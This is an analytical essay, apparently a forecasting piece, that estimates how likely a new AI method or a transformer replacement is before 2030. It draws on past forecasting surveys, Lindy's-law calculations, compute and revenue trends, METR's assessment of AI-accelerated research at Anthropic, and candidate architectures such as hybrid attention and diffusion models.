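People who follow AI closely can also overestimate how much everyone else notices it. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

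The fact that forecasts of test scores were too low therefore doesn't justify raising every AI forecast. The survey respondents were fairly accurate about several tests, but they predicted half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Epoch AI suggested that they had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. The tests also measure tidy tasks with clear feedback, so people can't tell from an accurate forecast of a test score how soon the related work will change.

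### What the surveys can show about stagnation

None of these median forecasts predicted that progress would stop. In Steinhardt's contest, the median forecast of 13% on MATH meant nearly doubling the score in a year, and it was still far too low. The LEAP panel's closest question to one about stagnation covered three scenarios for 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave 28% to slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society, and 23% to rapid progress. One reader argued that this summary misreports the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even in the slow scenario, AI could keep improving every year.

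The record counts against claim (b), that capabilities will plateau. If people who expected steady improvement repeatedly underestimated test scores, someone who expected almost no improvement would have done even worse. Capabilities could still plateau later if spending levels off or a method stops producing gains. But anyone who forecasts a plateau needs a specific reason to expect the trend to break, and a general feeling that AI is overhyped has been a poor reason.

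These questions are mostly useless for testing claim (c) because they don't separate method from scale. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) came closer. It found that scores rose very slowly with model size, and said that substantial progress would require "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale" if that trend continued. Both scale and method had changed in Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50%. It was a very large transformer with extra training on mathematical text, and it wrote out its working and chose the most common of many answers.

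A few predictions in these collections were about methods. In 2020 the State of AI Report correctly predicted that networks based on attention would take over computer vision. In October 2024 a forecaster in Taylor's sample bet that within a year most people would stop using Adam, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Taylor judged this partly correct because a newer procedure called Muon had become popular and two leading Chinese models used it. These changes are small compared with replacing the transformer, and two predictions are too few to show how well people foresee new methods.

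Skill at forecasting test scores doesn't show whom to trust on the larger questions, either. In the tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks. The next group of questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will bear on claim (d), but it may not show whether the progress came from methods or scale.

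A panel could address that by also asking what the best 2026 method would score with the compute of the best 2029 system.

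## How likely a new method is before 2030

Until a panel asks that question, forecasters have to estimate the chance of a new method more crudely, for example from how long it has been since the last one.

### An estimate from the age of the last advance

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to people who say human-level AI must be far away because it needs a "new paradigm". He asked how new the paradigm would have to be. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model. That would take an advance about as big as the transformer. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as big as deep learning.

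Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a years will probably last about another a. Here it assumes that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between the last advance and the next. If that interval is T years long, then a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next advance arrives within t years if T is less than a + t, which is the same as a/T being greater than a/(a + t). The chance of that is

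P = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

So if the last advance came a years ago, there is a 50% chance of another within a years and a 25% chance within a/3. When Alexander wrote, in May 2026, the transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning, by his dating, was sixteen. He therefore gave a 25% chance of another transformer-sized advance within three years, and a 25% chance of one as big as deep learning within about five. He pointed out that people who expect AGI from language models alone expect it about as soon.

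From early December 2026 to the end of 2029 is about 3.1 years. The table applies the formula to the advances on Alexander's list.

| Last advance of the required size | Years ago | Chance of another by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16.5 | 16% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9.5 | 24% |
| Training on human feedback, and chatbots (2022) | 4 | 43% |
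| Reasoning models (2024) | 2.2 | 58% |

The choice of row affects the estimate far more than anything else. Someone who regards reasoning models as more training will count from 2017 and get 24%, while someone who regards them as a new method will count from 2024 and get 58%. The two judges who couldn't agree on the 2023 forecast would disagree about this one for the same reason.

### How far to trust the rule

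The rule uses only the age of the last advance, so its predictions vary widely. For the wait until the next transformer-sized advance, the middle 90% of predictions run from six months to 180 years.

Counting advances uses a little more information. Alexander lists three after 2010, in 2017, 2022 and 2024, which is one every 5.5 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more by the end of 2029 is 1 − e^(−3.1/5.5), or about 43%. If only the transformer was big enough to count, the rate is one every 16.5 years and the chance falls to 17%. These figures are close to the ones in the table, but they come from the same list, which Alexander wrote knowing which ideas had worked.

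Hindsight about the dates of past breakthroughs changes the estimate only slightly. Researchers were using attention for translation in 2014, and a historian could call the transformer a refinement of that work. Counting from 2014 lowers the estimate from 24% to 20%. Hindsight matters more for recent work, because an important method may not look important at first. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replied that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a laboratory with today's computers could do so quickly. If scaling up still took a year, someone would have to find the new method by the end of 2028, and the chance would fall to 18%. But the method may already be in a paper that few people have noticed.

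The formula also treats every year alike, although far more people work on AI now than in 2017. Suppose the chance of finding a new method depends on research effort rather than time, and that effort has grown by 20% a year and will continue to. The next three years will then contain nearly as much effort as the last nine and a half, which raises the estimate from 24% to 48%. But researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. If each year's extra effort only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ones, the estimate returns to 24%. Alexander thinks the two effects usually cancel out, but that the unusual growth of AI research will bring the next advance somewhat sooner than the rule predicts.

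The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-like model as fast as possible, shows how quickly ideas can get harder to find. By early 2025, 21 innovations had cut the training time by a factor of 15. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a later count by METR, which found 82 steps and a factor of 33. If the two counts are comparable, each of the first 21 steps made training about 14% faster on average, and each of the next 61 about 1.3% faster. METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed took roughly 16 hours of human work, and the contributors it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. But these are refinements of one small model, and a new kind of model would have its own easy improvements.

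### A break with the past or many small steps

In the 2025 discussion of *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis argued that the next big advance probably wouldn't come from adjusting language models. Training can turn one set of network parameters into a very different one through small changes that each help a little, but inventors usually can't reach a new technology that way. Nobody built an aeroplane by improving a carriage, or a nuclear bomb by improving TNT. Cars replaced horses, but their makers combined ideas from elsewhere. Ruthenis expected AGI to come in the same way, from a line of research that was out of favour at the time.

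Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied that progress can be smooth without a path of that kind, as long as there are many separate improvements, most of them small. He cited the speedrun, where the 21 innovations changed almost every part of the model and its training, from attention to the precision of the arithmetic.

Ruthenis's main example from AI was the change from simple, fully connected networks to transformers. Kwa and others answered that this change had taken many steps. Researchers had developed recurrent networks, then LSTMs, then attention, and had separately invented the skip connections that let signals bypass a layer. By the end of 2017, a paper that didn't mention the transformer had also reported scaling laws for LSTMs. On a graph of the best language-model scores over time, Kwa saw no jump when transformers arrived, only a possible change in slope of less than a factor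 of two.

Kwa agreed that a technology from another lineage often takes over, but doubted that performance jumps when it does. Ruthenis said he had meant a change in design, not in performance. He suggested that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that people tinker with it for years until it is slightly better and so commercially viable. A graph of the best performance would therefore hardly show the change.

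Kwa described how events might go if AGI arrives around 2033 and needs a big innovation. Someone invents a moderately different architecture in 2027, it overtakes the transformer in 2029, and AI then improves 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He gave even odds that another single big architectural idea, if one appeared, would change only the rate of progress.

Kwa has better evidence about performance than Ruthenis, because Kwa cited measurements while Ruthenis relied mainly on analogies. History supports Ruthenis on lineage, though takeovers by methods from a different lineage are rare within machine learning. The latest clear case anyone in the discussion gave was from 2014, when neural networks began to replace hand-designed translation systems.

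Small improvements in methods are enough to refute claim (c), that capabilities will rise only through compute and training. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, these improvements would pass the tenfold threshold by the end of 2029 without any major new idea. Claim (a), that the best systems will still be transformers, is much more likely to hold, because it fails only if another lineage takes over. If that change is as smooth as Kwa expects, a question about breaks in the trend won't detect it.

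### Why the date is usually 2030

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year since the start of the deep learning era, while the best chips have improved by only about 35% a year, so spending has roughly tripled every year to make up the difference. Dario Amodei has estimated that a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would cost about $10 billion to train, and on past trends someone would train it around 2028. If spending kept tripling, the largest run would cost $90 billion in 2030 and $810 billion in 2032, which is more than 2% of US output. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build. So compute growth has to slow at some point, and around 2030 is a reasonable guess.

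Growth in AI computing power has already slowed by one measure. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), but Epoch expects that pace to slow too.

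Rising revenue could delay the limit. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. That rate can't last, because OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year in July 2026, and two more years of eightfold growth would take them to $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of US output. If their revenue only tripled each year, it would reach $2.7 trillion by mid-2029, a huge but not absurd sum. The money might therefore last until 2030, but probably not much longer.

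A slowdown in compute could make new methods rarer, because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling, after three years researchers will have an eighth of the compute they would have had, and with the same labour their work will go only 39% as fast. The largest experiments may also be the most valuable, since Gundlach and his colleagues found that the benefits of new algorithms grow with scale.

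Alexander argues the opposite. As long as more compute keeps improving language models, the leading laboratories have no need to risk money on an untried design. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried the proposals they already had, after which progress would continue. Reasoning models partly support this, because OpenAI had one ready when the returns to larger pretraining runs fell. But OpenAI had started that work in 2021, so a few months looks optimistic for an idea that nobody has developed yet.

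A shortage of compute would probably slow the steady supply of small improvements, but also make companies more willing to replace the transformer. Most of the second effect would come after 2030, because the slowdown has to happen first and a replacement then takes time to develop.

Earlier predictions of a slowdown have been premature. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, noted that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.5 months. Its author expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of training compute, and plotted one trend returning to the older doubling time of seven months by the end of 2026. In November METR reported that progress at Anthropic had instead sped up.

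### How much AI is speeding up the research

That finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It matters for the chance of a new method because the rule of thumb is based on calendar years, and a year of research may now produce more progress than it used to.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week study of Anthropic by METR staff, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

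Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well. With every developer's models included, the estimate was 1.4 times. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before October 2025, which would make the later rise look bigger.

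Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos and no lasting acceleration. Scores for unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, though METR, which had those scores, didn't test the models itself.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their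 own work.

A twelvefold gain in personal speed and a twofold gain in overall progress can both be right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more productive labour would have to be for overall progress to double. Overall progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Methods depend in turn on labour and research compute. If those matter equally and research compute doesn't speed up, labour has to become nine times as productive to make methods improve three times as fast. Cotra allowed for smaller shares and for ideas getting harder to find, and settled on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

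The same arithmetic gives strong evidence against claim (c). If methods used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and now advance three times as fast, they now supply three quarters of it. Three quarters is probably too high, because some of the gain might come from longer answers or from tuning models to the benchmarks. But an explanation based on scale would still have to account for why progress sped up when the growth of training compute didn't.

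Tadepalli questions how much of the acceleration is due to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and counting that compute separately cuts AI's share to below half. That share doesn't affect whether the methods improved. The test compares old and new recipes at equal compute, regardless of who or what found the new one.

The biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check the conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could say where a redaction mattered but couldn't show what it covered. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would test claim (c) most directly, and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR did say it had seen no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration.

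If research is going twice as fast and continues at that rate, the next 3.1 years will produce about as much progress as 6.1 years at the old pace. Alexander's rule then gives a 37% chance of another advance as big as the transformer and a 65% chance of another as big as reasoning models. If research is going 1.4 times as fast, the chances are about 30% and 62%.

These adjustments assume that AI helps find new kinds of method as much as it helps refine old ones, but there is less evidence that it helps find new ones. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. In a test by Prime Intellect, AI agents tried to reduce the number of training steps that a NanoGPT model needed from a baseline of 3,290. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, got to 2,726 after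 nearly nine days, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. That is impressive, but it is refinement. About 30% for a transformer-sized advance and 60% for one the size of reasoning models therefore seem better estimates than the higher pair.

### The candidates

If a successor to the transformer leads the field before 2030, it probably already exists in an early form. By 2026, researchers had published results for four kinds of candidate, few of which would replace the transformer outright.

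Ordinary attention compares every position with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. With linear attention the work only doubles, but its fixed-size memory can lose details. Most developers who use linear attention therefore build hybrids, which keep some ordinary attention layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, three in every four layers use a form of linear attention. The company MiniMax built its M1 model mostly on linear attention, then returned to ordinary attention for M2 later that year.

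A hybrid that mainly reduces the compute needed for long texts is best described as transformer progress, because it does much the same work. A model with no ordinary attention would count as a replacement for the transformer. The rule that at least half the layers must use ordinary attention is stricter, and Qwen3-Next already fails it. If a model like Qwen3-Next led the field in 2029, claim (a) could fail without users noticing any difference.

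Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing each token. This gives the network some of the recurrence that Lunt thought transformers lacked, and lets it do more computation without producing extra tokens. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025, did better on reasoning tests when it repeated its middle layers more times. It would count as transformer progress because it uses ordinary transformer layers and changes only the number of passes, though Lunt would presumably call it a new architecture.

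The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a more radical recurrent design, attracted great excitement in mid-2025. It had only 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples, yet it did better than o3-mini on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. One enthusiast gave a 75% chance that a model from this line of research would match GPT-4 within six months. ARC Prize then found that an ordinary transformer did about as well in its place, and that most of the benefit came from other sources, including repeated refinement of the answer. The enthusiast later became less confident. So far the design is neither transformer progress nor a replacement, because nobody has shown that it can handle language. The excitement faded quickly, which is a reason to discount striking results from small models on one kind of puzzle.

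Diffusion language models, which draft many words at once, have become fairly capable. LLaDA, a research model with 8 billion parameters, roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size in 2025. Google showed an experimental diffusion version of Gemini that could write more than 1,000 tokens a second. These models are a new architecture under Carlini's rule, but most of them still use a transformer, so someone counting attention layers would call them transformer progress. Counting layers is more sensible here because the models' main advantage so far has been speed, and writing text of similar quality faster wouldn't show that transformers had reached a limit.

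Learning after deployment, which Sutton says language models lack, could change the most. TTT-Discover, a January 2026 method, keeps training a model on a single hard problem while the model tries to solve it, and has produced faster code for graphics processors. But the model learns only for that problem. METR (2026) also warned that the size of such contributions is hard to judge against human effort. People mostly report the successes, which makes them hard to generalize from.

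Building models that retain what they learn during use has a commercial obstacle as well as a technical one. Each customer would need a separate copy of the model, and would lose what that copy had learned whenever the developer released a better model. This makes a separate copy a poor investment when new models appear every few months. It would be a better investment if progress slowed, which is one way a slowdown could lead to a new method.

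A transformer that learned steadily from its own work would be consistent with claim (a) but would refute claim (c) if the old method couldn't match it with the same total compute. Of the four candidates, this is the most likely to produce an advance that everyone would call qualitative, but also the least developed.

| Candidate | Main benefit so far | How it would count |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid attention | Cheaper long texts | Transformer progress; a replacement if no ordinary attention remains |
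| Looped transformers | More computation per token | Transformer progress |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | High scores on some puzzles | Neither, so far |
| Diffusion language models | Speed | Transformer progress if the network is a transformer; a replacement under Carlini's rule |
| Learning after deployment | Better results on single problems | Transformer progress, and a new method |

Most of these results make transformers cheaper or faster, or extend what they can do. None gives a leading laboratory much reason to abandon them. About 15% seems a fair estimate of the chance that a design without ordinary attention will replace transformers by the end of 2029. Alexander's rule gives 24%. Manifold's 52% for Carlini's question implies a far higher chance of replacement, partly because Carlini's rule counts every diffusion model as a new architecture. The chance that a new way of training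 or using transformers will matter as much as reasoning models did is about four times the 15% estimated for replacement.
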